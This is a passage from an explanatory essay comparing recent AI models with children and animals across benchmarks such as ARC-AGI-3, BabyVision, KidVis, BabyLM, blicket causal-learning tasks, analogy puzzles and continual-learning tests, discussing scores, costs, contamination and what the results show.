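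The score also doesn't account for cost. The run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, while ARC Prize's human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The higher cost doesn't make Astra a less efficient learner by Chollet's definition, which concerns knowledge and practice, but it limits what we can conclude from the comparison about replacing people.

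In OpenAI's launch post, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and that it warned from the start that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Both positions are consistent with Chollet's statement in the spring, reported in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI.

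### Practice on similar puzzles

Chollet's definition requires a tester to account for experience, but nobody outside a company knows how much its model was trained on similar tasks. The technical report on ARC-AGI-3 argues that leading models had been trained on a lot of material like the earlier puzzles. During a test on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers in a prompt that didn't mention the test or any colours. In its reasoning, it still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in ARC puzzles.

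This is good evidence that Gemini's training included ARC material. It is weaker evidence that Google was aiming for a higher score, since the public puzzles and many discussions of them are online, and the report says the exposure may have been incidental. But a developer could easily train for the test deliberately by having a model invent and solve new puzzles, checking the answers automatically, and training the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, a supposedly new puzzle might closely resemble one the model had already practised.

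The ARC Prize Foundation protects its tests mainly by keeping items private. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still practise on similar puzzles. In ARC-AGI-2, the foundation gave the public and private evaluation puzzles the same format and matched them for difficulty, so a developer could use the public puzzles as a guide to the private ones.

ARC-AGI-3 has stronger protection. Only 25 games are public, and the 110 private ones are harder and use largely different rules. The designers also checked whether one short program could solve two games and treated any such pair as probably too similar.

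A company could still train a model on thousands of invented grid games that come without instructions. The model might learn habits that work whatever the rules are, such as trying each key once and watching what changes. The technical report counts this as overfitting to the type of test. ARC Prize says it will discount such gains on its official leaderboard "to the extent possible", but it can do little about them when it can't inspect the training data.

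It isn't obvious that this kind of practice should disqualify a model, because many people have also practised on video games for years, though on far fewer of them. Someone who solves a new game after playing fifty others has generalised much further than a model that solves it after training on a million very similar games. If both take the same number of actions, they would get the same ARC-AGI-3 score, even though they would not be equally intelligent by Chollet's definition.

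Keeping games private also limits what outside researchers can test. *Schema* (2026), a paper on a system that learns such games by writing programs, tests it only on the 25 public games because the foundation does not release the others for general academic use. Outside researchers also can't repeat Astra's result, because ARC Prize measured it on the 55 "semi-private" games. To test a company's model on these games, ARC Prize has to send them through the company's servers, and it acknowledges a small risk that they will leak. It keeps another 55 games under tighter control for its competition.

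Astra's score is thus unlikely to come from memorised answers, but it may come from practice on similar games. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% within six months of the games' release could reflect either general improvement or training aimed at this kind of game. Testers could learn more by giving models an unfamiliar kind of task without announcing it first, so that developers have no time to prepare.

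### Tests built from ordinary games

ARC-AGI-3 tests only a small part of what people learn, so even a fair win on it is limited in scope. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real situations. It is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves, but had not named a successor to ARC-AGI-3 when it published Astra's results.

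*AI GameStore* (2026) argues that testers should measure progress towards human-like intelligence across the whole range of games that people could make and enjoy. Its platform produces synthetic versions and variants of real games, so the supply of tests can keep growing. In principle, this makes practising on a fixed set of games less useful, because testers can replace games as models master them.

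The two tests differ in how familiar their games are. ARC Prize tries to avoid any resemblance to existing games, which makes the starting knowledge of people and models easier to compare but makes the games look artificial. Ordinary games are a better sample of what people choose to do, but they bring in prior knowledge that is hard to measure, since a model may have read guides to the original game and a person may have played it for years. A model that does well on a variant may be learning the new rules or applying what it knows about the old ones. A tester could distinguish between these by changing a single rule and counting how many moves the player needs to notice.

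The range of games is also still limited. *AI GameStore* calls the platform a modest beginning and plans to add more games that require long-term planning and reasoning about several other players. It also proposes longer games with richer storylines, in which a player has to remember earlier events and build an understanding of the game's world over time.

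## Visual puzzles that young children solve

The ARC-AGI-3 games that GPT-6 Astra learned to play are hard because nobody explains the rules. Puzzles in children's books have obvious instructions but require the child to look carefully, for example to find which of three tangled lines leads to the treasure or which shadow matches the picture. *BabyVision*, the January 2026 benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro could not count blocks, is a collection of such puzzles.

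### How the puzzles were chosen

Chen and colleagues used textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development to draw up 22 types of puzzle in four groups: telling similar shapes apart, following lines, picturing solid objects and finding patterns. They picked about 100 pictures as examples and searched the web for similar ones, which produced about 4,000 candidates. They then removed pictures that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge.

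Annotators then wrote a question for each usable picture, with an answer and an explanation of why it was right. Two experts checked each question independently, and it was kept only if both agreed on the answer and the reasoning. About a third of the 388 remaining questions are multiple choice, and the rest ask for a short answer such as a number.

Children took a separate 20-question pilot, not the full test. The 80 children, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, came from one school and had a 45-minute class period to answer the questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the only model that consistently beat the three-year-olds, but it was about 20 points, or four questions, behind the six-year-olds. The pilot had fewer questions than puzzle types, so it can't show which types a six-year-old can do.

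Chen and colleagues say that even three-year-olds solve the puzzles effortlessly, which is doubtful for some types. The adults, who all had degrees, got only 78% right when matching a flat pattern to a folded cube, and 80% when looking for identical figures.

The developmental research behind the benchmark also covers simpler abilities. By three or four months, infants expect a hidden object to go on existing. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke hypothesizes that people are born with systems for representing objects, space, numbers and other agents, which she calls core knowledge. But an infant who expects a hidden ball to be there still can't work out how many blocks are hidden in a drawing. *BabyVision* tests skills that children build on core knowledge, so a model's failure doesn't show that it lacks core knowledge.

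### Results by type of puzzle

The comparison with adults is firmer, because sixteen of them answered all 388 questions. The models' scores are averages over three runs.

| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the blocks in a drawn stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Connect the ends of tangled lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Find the way through a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
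| Observe lines that cross | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Find the identical figures | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Find the figure that differs | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% |
| Choose the view of an object from another side | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| **All 388 questions** | **94.1%** | **49.7%** | **34.4%** |

The other models did worse. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2% overall, and the best model with openly available weights scored 22.2%.

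Gemini scored 83.3% on one kind of line puzzle and 13.2% on another, so its difficulty with lines depends on the puzzle. The puzzle types average about 18 questions each, so a single question is worth five or six percentage points. The gaps for counting blocks and connecting lines are far too large to be due to the small number of questions, but smaller differences between types may mean little.

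Earlier research helps explain how models with such weak visual skills could do well on college-level questions about pictures. One study found that a model could answer 42.9% of the questions in MMMU without seeing the pictures, apparently by using clues in the text. *BabyVision*'s questions average only 26 words, so their text offers far fewer clues.

### A second test with children of six and seven

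The six visual abilities in *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) are concentrating on a target, following a path, telling details apart, remembering what things look like, judging positions in space, and recognising an object from an incomplete picture. The list comes partly from John Carroll, whose work on human intelligence also informed the ten-ability AGI score.

Ten tasks, each with 50 multiple-choice questions, test these abilities in pairs. They include reading a clock, solving a jigsaw, finding a shape hidden among crossing lines, and finding numbers in order in a scrambled grid. One task shows bodies with unusual features, such as extra fingers, and the model has to count what is there.

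| | Overall | Following a path | Visual memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 6–7 | 95.32 | 95.78 | 96.44 |
| GPT-5 | 67.33 | 48.00 | 82.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.51 | 50.67 | 81.33 |
| GPT-4o | 40.05 | 28.67 | 52.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, the best open model | 38.58 | 32.67 | 42.00 |

The human figures come from three children, which is enough to show that some children of this age find the tasks easy but too few to reliably estimate how a typical six-year-old would do. The decimal places make the figures look more precise than they are. Still, following paths was GPT-5's weakest ability on *KidVis*, which is consistent with its successor's trouble with mazes and tangled lines on *BabyVision*. No one appears to have published *KidVis* results for newer models.

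Wang and colleagues also report that larger models are not reliably better at these tasks, which they call a "Scaling Law Paradox". They compared models with different numbers of parameters (adjustable values) within three open families. Qwen3-VL scored 34.3 with 4 billion parameters, 38.6 with 8 billion and 36.3 with 30 billion. LLaVA-NeXT scored 23.8 with 8 billion, 30.1 with 72 billion and 29.8 with 110 billion. InternVL3.5's scores barely changed with size.

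Wang and colleagues suggest that the language part of a larger model overthinks simple pictures and produces plausible details that aren't there. The results don't really require this explanation, because luck alone could easily produce a two-point drop on a test of 500 questions. Many of the open models also did no better than guessing on tasks such as following a path, and we can't learn much about the effect of size from a test on which every model scores near chance.

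*BabyVision* reports slightly different results, in which model size seems to help somewhat. Qwen3-VL models set to reason before answering scored 14.6% with 4 billion parameters, 13.1% with 8 billion, 17.4% with 32 billion and 22.2% with 235 billion. The largest model, nearly 60 times the size of the smallest, scored only 7.6 points higher.

### How detail could get lost between picture and answer

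Chen and colleagues blame what they call the "verbalization bottleneck". On their account, a model deals with a picture like this:

1. It converts the picture into codes that its language-processing part can use.
2. It reasons about these codes mostly in words, for example by describing each option and comparing the descriptions.
3. Any detail that the codes and words failed to capture is no longer available, so longer reasoning can't recover it.

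This process preserves information such as "a red car on a road" well, but not the exact curve of an edge or the exact point where two lines cross.

Gemini's written reasoning shows how this might happen. In one puzzle, it had to choose the piece that fits a gap in a structure of hexagons. It described one option as having a "shoulder" and another a narrow "neck", compared the descriptions and chose the wrong piece. A person can just compare the outlines. In another puzzle, lines lead from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini described the plastic cup's line as running down the left side, along the bottom and up to the green bin, but it had switched to another line at a crossing. It matched the cup to the apple core's bin and the apple core to the cup's.

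These examples are suggestive, but Chen and colleagues inferred the cause from the models' answers and did not examine what happens inside the models. The codes in the first step are lists of numbers, which could in principle record a curve precisely. The codes might lack the detail, or they might contain it but the model can't use it.

Counting blocks fits the explanation poorly, even though Chen and colleagues use it as an example. A stack of blocks is easy to describe completely in words by listing the height of each column. If a model gets the count wrong, it must often have misread the heights from the drawing.

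*KidVis* offers other possible causes. Models commonly start by cutting a picture into small square patches, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this breaks up continuous lines. The information would then be lost before any words were involved. They also found that models often report what is typical rather than what is in the picture. For example, a model shown a cat with five legs may answer that it has four. Five legs are easy to describe in words, so this error needs a separate explanation.

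### Evidence from training and drawing

Chen and colleagues tested part of their explanation by training a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,400 similar puzzles. The training rewarded correct answers, which tends to encourage longer and better organised verbal reasoning. If the model is limited by having to put the puzzles into words, this training should help least with those that are hardest to describe.

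The model's overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. It gained about six or seven points on shapes, solid objects and patterns, but lost 1.2 points on following lines. Chen and colleagues take this as support, since a winding line is especially hard to describe. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from one small model, the loss amounts to about one question, and the results varied between line puzzles. The model got 8.8 points worse at connecting lines and 8.3 points better at finding routes on a metro map.

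Drawing should be a more direct test, because people often solve a maze by tracing the route with a finger, and children can draw an answer before they can explain it. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted 280 of the questions for models that produce images, which had to mark their answers on the picture by circling the odd figure or drawing the path. Another model judged the drawings, and on one set it agreed with human judges 96% of the time.

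| Puzzles answered by drawing | NanoBanana-Pro | GPT-Image-1.5 | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the figure that differs | 35.4% | 12.5% | 2.1% |
| Find the way through a maze | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Connect the ends of tangled lines | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **All 280 questions** | **18.3%** | **9.8%** | **4.8%** |

All three models failed every maze and tangled-line puzzle, where drawing should have helped most if having to use words were the main obstacle. The paper's introduction mentions promising gains in following lines, but its results don't show any.

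But the failure doesn't refute the explanation, because image generators may be worse than Gemini at understanding the question, and drawing an unbroken path is itself difficult for them. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing these scores directly with those for written answers. A fairer test would have one model solve the same puzzles both in writing and by drawing.

### Newer scores, with and without code

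Both groups concluded that progress would probably require new model designs. Chen and colleagues wanted designs that keep the picture available throughout the reasoning. But scores on *BabyVision* soon rose a lot, and at least some of the improvement came without an obvious change of that kind.

The figures below come from the companies that made the models, except the score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which comes from Qwen, Alibaba's AI team. NVIDIA lists the Kimi K3 result as reported by a partner.

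| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6% | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | – |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 85.7% |

By November 2026, an aggregator of benchmark results listed even higher scores claimed by developers, about 82% without tools and 95% with the programming language Python. If those claims are right, the best model with Python has caught up with the adults, who scored 94.1%, though the test conditions differed.

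The most informative comparison is between the two models with 27 billion parameters. The newer one scored more than twice as high without code. It also beat a much larger relative, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for which Alibaba Cloud lists scores of 52.3% and 43.3%. Qwen says it built the 3.8 series on the same architecture as the 3.5 series. Getting well past Gemini 3 Pro's 49.7% therefore didn't require a larger model or a wholly new design, and better training is the most likely reason for the improvement.

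That training may have included very similar puzzles, or the questions themselves, because Chen and colleagues took their pictures from the web and released the whole benchmark. A new set of unpublished puzzles would show how much of the gain carries over. Qwen reports only an overall score, so the model could still score near zero on counting blocks. Because no children took the full test, nobody can convert 65.7% into an equivalent age.

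Models score even higher when they can run code. A model with a code interpreter can write a short program to enlarge one corner of a picture, subtract one drawing from another to find the differences, or follow pixels of the same colour from one end of a line to the other. Some developers now treat this as a normal part of how a model processes images. Meta's *Muse Spark*, for example, does its visual reasoning in what Meta calls "a real execution environment".

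In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* documentation, using Python raised five models' *BabyVision* scores by between 4 and 30 points. One model went from 36.5% to 40.5%, and another from 49.7% to 80.2%. Code can also change how models compare. Two models that scored 39.8% and 51.6% without Python both scored about 68% with it. Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-27B are one point apart without code and 15 points apart with it. A score with code therefore depends partly on how well the model programs and whether it has learned to use a program when it can't see something clearly.

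The large gains also suggest why the models failed. To write a program that solves a puzzle, a model has to identify what to look for, so the models must often have lacked only accurate measurements. This is equally consistent with the idea that detail is lost before the reasoning starts and with the explanation based on patches.

### Whether measuring pixels counts as seeing

Chen and colleagues designed *BabyVision* to test basic visual skills with as little help from language as possible. A model that writes a program to trace a line is using its skill with text to make up for poor vision, which Hendrycks and colleagues would call a capability contortion. The scores without code are therefore the right measure of vision alone.

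Anyone judging what the whole system can do has good reason to prefer the scores with code, since a user who needs the blocks in a diagram counted doesn't care how the model counts them. But those scores make the comparison with people uneven, because Chen and colleagues don't mention giving their adults image software. The adults would presumably have made fewer mistakes if they could have laid one figure over another on a screen.

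The choice matters most when we use the puzzles to predict performance on other tasks. A child who can follow a line through a printed tangle can probably also work out which cable behind a desk belongs to the lamp. A program that follows pixels of one colour may solve the printed puzzle perfectly but lose track of the cable where it passes into shadow. Writing and running programs also takes time, which a model may not have if the object it is watching moves.

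A tester could measure this difference by building some of the puzzles out of string and wooden blocks and photographing them in ordinary light. If a model using code did about as well on the photographs as on the drawings, its method would be a reasonable substitute for the child's ability on still pictures. If its score dropped much more than a child's on the photographs, its high score on the drawings would mostly be due to clean lines and flat colours being easy for a program to measure.

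## How children learn from little experience

Children who can follow a tangled line at age six have learned that, how to talk, and everything else they know in six years. Language models learn from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A system that needs a lot of experience to learn can do fewer tasks, because many tasks offer little to learn from. For example, a new employee can learn an office's filing system in a few days, even though nobody has written thousands of guides to it.

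### Words heard and words read

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites research suggesting that children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five. At that rate, a ten-year-old has heard about 100 million. Developers typically train large language models on trillions of words, and one trillion is 10,000 times what the ten-year-old has heard.

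Comparing how many words models and children learn from is a little unfair to the models, because they also learn far more facts from those words than any child knows, including facts about contract law and organic chemistry. A more informative test is to train a model on about as many words as a child hears and see what it learns.

### What models learn from a child's share of words

Entrants in BabyLM, a competition held every year since 2023, train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

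Individual people agree with the grammar test's answer key about 90% of the time. Bazin and colleagues report that the best BabyLM model in their review scored 81% after training on 10 million words and only 86% after training on 100 million. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some models from the 2025 round did about as well on this test as a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, so learning common grammar evidently doesn't take trillions of words.

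The small models do much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "the man who is tall is happy" into a question, a speaker must move the second "is" to the front. Moving the first gives the ungrammatical "is the man who tall is happy?" Bazin and colleagues found that small models hardly beat chance at forming questions, whether they had trained on 10 million words or 50 million.

Language models trained on few words also know little about the world. One test asks which of two sentences better fits a situation, so guessing scores 50%. The model described in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) had the highest score among entries trained on 100 million words, at 59.5%, according to its developers in September 2026. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained smaller models on speech recorded in individual families' homes, and these scored almost exactly 50%. But the largest set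 of recordings it listed had about 726,000 tokens, less than a month of what a child hears, so the result doesn't show that a whole childhood of speech would be too little.

Progress has also been uneven. In the 100-million-word track of the 2025 BabyLM round, the best competition entry averaged 58.4 on language tasks, below the 63.0 scored by a model based on the previous year's winner. Many entrants tried presenting easy texts before hard ones, as a child might meet them, but changes to the model's design or training method worked better. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round, which added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, with a workshop planned for late October 2026.

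Even these models get more exposure to language than the word limits suggest. Under the current rules, a model can go through its 100 million words ten times, for a total of a billion words. The organisers originally set no limit, arguing that people can return to sentences they remember. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers never justified this, and that a child hears each sentence only once.

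Wilcox (2025) and other organisers concluded from the first round that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in the way a child plausibly does. Bazin and colleagues are more doubtful because their review found no grammar test on which the models consistently reach human level. Both views are consistent with models that have learned most of the common patterns but few of the rare ones.

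### What evolution and the senses add

Children have much more to work with than the number of words they hear would suggest. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences children hear are consistent with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably learn the right one. He concluded that they must be born with constraints on the grammars they consider. If so, children inherit through evolution some of what a model has to learn from text.

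The size of the human genome limits how much evolution can have supplied. The genome has about three billion letters, at two bits each, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. A trillion words of plain text take up roughly 8,000 times as much space. Children therefore can't inherit anything like a model's training data, but they could inherit a good method of learning, which might need very little space.

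BabyLM hasn't settled whether Chomsky was right that learning a language requires built-in grammatical constraints. If a model without them had reached human level after training on about as many words as a child encounters, it would have shown that they aren't necessary. Bazin and colleagues point out that the failures so far don't show that the constraints are necessary, since a better model might still succeed.

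Children also see, touch and hear the things people talk about, and a film of everything a child sees would contain far more data than a transcript of what she hears. Yet none of the BabyLM entries that trained on pictures as well as text beat the organisers' own models. This is weak evidence about children, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling a cup while somebody talks about it. Charpentier and colleagues also suspect that the way they supplied the pictures hurt the models' performance. Children born blind learn to speak fluently, so sight can't account for the whole difference between children and models.

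Conversation may also help children learn from little experience. In the 2025 round, some entrants let a larger model correct or score their model's writing, but none of these entries beat the best ones trained on text alone. In one comparison, models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same grammar score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children may respond to things models can't pick up from a transcript, such as who is speaking.

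If evolution prepared children to learn quickly, perhaps we should treat a model's training as the equivalent of evolution and test how well the finished model learns something new. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on BabyLM's limited data couldn't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. They cite research in which the mechanism for this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A model trained on trillions of words can learn this way, so researchers can give it and a child the same few observations and compare what they conclude.

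### Working out what switches on a machine

Psychologists often test how children learn about causes with a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects are on it. They call those objects "blickets", a made-up word, so the child can't rely on what people have already told her. The rule is either that any single blicket switches the box on or that it takes a combination of blickets.

With three objects, there are eleven possibilities, according to *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022). In seven of them a single blicket is enough, and in four the box needs a combination. A child might narrow them down like this:

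1. She tries object A alone, and nothing happens. If one blicket is enough, A isn't a blicket.
2. She tries B alone, and nothing happens. If one blicket is enough, only C can be a blicket.
3. She tries A and B together, and the box lights up. It must need a combination, and both A and B must be blickets.

Anyone who took it for granted that one blicket is enough would have given up on A and B after the second step.

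*Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) describes an on-screen version in which children place objects on the box, remove them and press a button to see what happens. In the final phase, they could play freely with a third box and three new objects. They explored in many ways, which the researchers took as a sign that the children had a rich set of ideas about how such machines might work. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) reports that even four-year-olds discovered which objects were blickets and used them to start the machine.

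Researchers in the same line of work gave language models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA, a written account of what the children had tried and seen, then asked questions such as whether the red object was a blicket. The models had trouble working out the rules, even though this was only half of the children's task, since the children had also chosen which objects to try.

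In a 2025 study summarised in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), systems built on language models reliably worked out the rule when a single object, called a blicket, was enough to activate a box, but failed when the box needed a combination. Adults share this bias towards single causes, while young children explore with fewer assumptions. The bias is reasonable in everyday life, where one switch usually turns on one light. A model with this bias does worse than a four-year-old but makes the same kind of mistake as an adult, so whether it falls short of people on this task depends on whether it is compared with children or adults.

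*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* also cites a 2026 benchmark on which smaller language models improved with size but were far from revising their hypotheses flexibly. These results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which found the hidden rules of nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games, could probably handle three objects and eleven possibilities, but only a test would show whether it considers combinations as readily as a child does.

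### New uses for familiar objects

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik think the blicket results reflect a difference between imitation and innovation. They use "imitation" to mean passing on existing knowledge or skills, and "innovation" to mean producing new ones through contact with the world. They see language models as powerful tools for imitation, like writing, print and libraries, and think it is a mistake to debate how intelligent a model is as an individual.

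They tested the distinction with everyday tools. In one problem, a person has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve and can choose between three objects:

- A coffee lid is closely associated with the sleeve but doesn't help.
- A plant pot looks nothing like the sleeve but can keep the heat off the person's hands.
- A succulent plant is irrelevant.

In the imitation part, the researchers showed the same objects and asked which went best with the sleeve, so the lid was the right answer. They tested 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults. The model scores below come from *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025), which discusses the same study.

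| | Which object goes with the tool? | Which object can replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3–7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | – | 58.9% |

Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for this kind of innovation. *Reasoning about Affordances* objects that GPT-4 scored 9.3 points below the children, but the children scored 10.5 points below the adults, and nobody concludes from that gap that children can't innovate. The objection is fair, because GPT-4 chose the useful object about three times in four, when guessing would have been right one time in three.

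By the original paper's reasoning, if a model can do something after learning from text, people may be able to learn to do it from what others have said and written. GPT-4's score suggests that much of what the test counts as innovation can be learned by what the paper calls imitation. Writers have described many objects and what they are made of, so a model can learn from text that a plant pot might shield a hand from heat, even if nobody has written about using one for coffee.

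Choosing a plant pot from three objects is also easier than thinking of one. Yiu and colleagues chose this format because young children find it hard to build new tools. The test therefore shows that children can recognise a good substitute, which is a more modest ability than invention. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are best treated as a record of models from that time.

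### Analogies with pictures

Seeing that a plant pot can do the job of a cardboard sleeve requires noticing that two very different objects share a useful property. Psychologists study this ability more directly with analogies, in which a person works out a relationship in one case and applies it to another.

*KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) uses pictures of toys and household objects. Each question shows an object before and after a change in its colour, size, number or orientation (a rotation or a mirror reflection). The person or model first identifies the kind of change, then specifies it (for example, that one more object appeared), and finally chooses the picture that shows the same change in a new object. The researchers tested 42 children aged three to five, who answered ten questions each, and 250 adults.

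The best of the four models, OpenAI's o1, did worse than the children at applying changes in number and reflections. Three of the models beat the children at recognising that a change involved colour or rotation, but the models generally got worse from one step to the next. In their weakest domains, the models often chose the wrong picture even after the researchers told them the rule. The children described most changes correctly and could then apply them.

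The questions themselves probably helped the children. Another 20 children who skipped the first two steps did worse at choosing the final picture. None of the ten children who tried a harder version did better than chance. In that version, the new object could start with a different colour, size, number or orientation from the one in the example. Young children's ability to apply a rule to a new case therefore has narrow limits too. On the harder version, o1 nearly matched adults when the change was in colour.

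The gap between o1 and the children is also less exact because the children gave only 84 answers for each of the five kinds of change, although the benchmark has 1,400 pictured changes. O1 tended to make more errors on the kinds that children found harder, so o1 and the children may have struggled for related reasons. The version of o1 tested dates from December 2024, before models improved greatly on *BabyVision*.

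### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) used letter puzzles instead of pictures in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* In one puzzle, "a b" changes to "a c", and the solver must say what "g h" changes to. Most people answer "g i", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The researchers then set the same puzzles in the Greek alphabet and in an invented one that begins * @ % ! ^ and continues with other keyboard symbols. The participants and the models could see the order of the symbols.

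They tested children aged seven to nine and 62 adults, and ran each model on more than 50 variants of the test.

| | Latin alphabet | Greek alphabet | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children aged 7–9 | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children weren't especially good at these puzzles, and GPT-4o easily beat them when the puzzles used ordinary letters. But when the puzzles used symbols instead, every model got much worse, while the children did as well on average as they had with letters, because they could use the order of the symbols as they used the order of the alphabet.

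In follow-up tests, the models could easily repeat a symbol, which doesn't require knowing the order. They struggled with symbols when the rule was to go back one place or forward two. But when asked directly, Claude 3.5 could name a symbol's neighbours about as well as a letter's, so it often had the knowledge and failed to use it in the analogy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly found that GPT models could usually say what came before and after a symbol in an invented alphabet.

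Stevenson and colleagues also put the models at a disadvantage by limiting each answer to ten tokens. A model had to respond almost immediately, while the children and adults could work through the order in their heads or point at the list. Newer models that reason at length before answering might write the list out and count along it. Later models have succeeded on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, some of which also define symbols within the task, so the 2024 results may no longer hold.

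### Learning that lasts after training

A child who learns that one machine needs two blickets can remember it when she sees another machine a week later. A language model normally can't, because its developers fix its weights before releasing it. They do this partly because many people use copies of the same model, so changing the weights for one user would mean either changing the model for everyone or storing a separate version. Training on new material can also damage old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. And if the weights kept changing, the results of the developers' safety tests would soon be out of date.

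Most systems therefore learn by changing what the model reads. The harness may save notes from one session and add them to the next prompt, search old files for relevant passages, or keep a long record of recent work in the context window. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts both changes to this stored information and changes to the weights as learning. Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 a score of zero for memory storage, would regard most of these methods as workarounds.

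Notes can hold simple facts, but it is less clear how much they help with complicated work, where the model also has to apply what it reads. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests whether models with fixed weights, including Claude Sonnet 5, can improve through feedback on 97 simulated tasks at a bank. The model talks to a customer and makes changes in a database, but it doesn't start with the bank's rules in front of it. In earlier published results, leading models solved about 25% of the tasks on a single attempt, and the best reached only about 40% when the researchers put the necessary documents in the prompt. Notes that only restated the bank's rules would therefore leave most of the failures in place. Notes about previous mistakes might help more, since they could show the model how to carry out a procedure it keeps getting wrong.

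Models also do badly in an unfamiliar workplace before they have had much chance to learn. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) tests models in 50 simulated scenarios with two to six tasks each. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest success rate, 35%, while GPT-5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet each had 23%. Gemini took about three times as many steps as Claude, so some of its lead may come from exploring more. These scores don't separate the ability to learn from the ability to do office work, and each scenario has too few tasks to show what a model would retain after several weeks.

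*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is designed to better separate learning from existing ability. More than 50 industry experts created 120 series of assignments from 89 professional roles. Each series has five levels, and the assignments differ, but something learned in one is useful in another. The researchers tested 11 models in 17 combinations of model and harness, and graded the work against more than 16,000 criteria. A tester can measure the effect of learning by comparing a system that has completed the earlier assignments with a fresh copy that starts at the fifth level. If both do equally well, the earlier assignments didn't help, even if both scores are high.

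Even a clear gain on such a test might not carry over to a real job. An employee's notes grow for months, some go out of date, and nobody marks which ones will matter for the next assignment. A person gradually stops needing many of her notes as the work becomes familiar, but a model with fixed weights has to reread them every time. If the harness fails to find the right note, the model works without what it recorded there.

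## Physical tasks that animals and children manage

Animals can't answer questions, so psychologists infer what they know from their behavior. Many experiments test whether an animal understands solid objects, such as whether it knows that food behind a screen is still there. Researchers have rebuilt several of these experiments for AI systems, so we can now test whether a model that can describe physical objects can also act on that knowledge, for example by finding its way around a wall.

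### Detours, hidden food and tools

In a detour task, the animal can see food behind a barrier, often a transparent one, and has to move away from the food first to reach it. In a hidden-object task, food disappears behind a screen and the animal has to look for it there. This tests object permanence, the knowledge that things continue to exist when out of sight. In a tool task, the animal has to use one object to get another. In the trap tube, a well-known example, food lies in a tube beside a hole, and an animal that pushes the food the wrong way loses it down the hole.

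An animal can succeed at such tasks without understanding them. After enough trials, it may push from the left only because that has worked before. Researchers therefore add controls, such as turning the tube over so that the trap is on top and nothing can fall into it. An animal that still avoids the trap may be acting out of habit.

These controls are less decisive than they seem. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) point out that adults sometimes avoid the harmless trap too, even though they know that things don't fall upwards. Tasks that look simple can also be hard for people; children, for example, don't reliably think of bending a wire into a hook until they are eight to ten years old. Voudouris and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should give these tests to people before using the tests to judge machines.

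### A simulated arena

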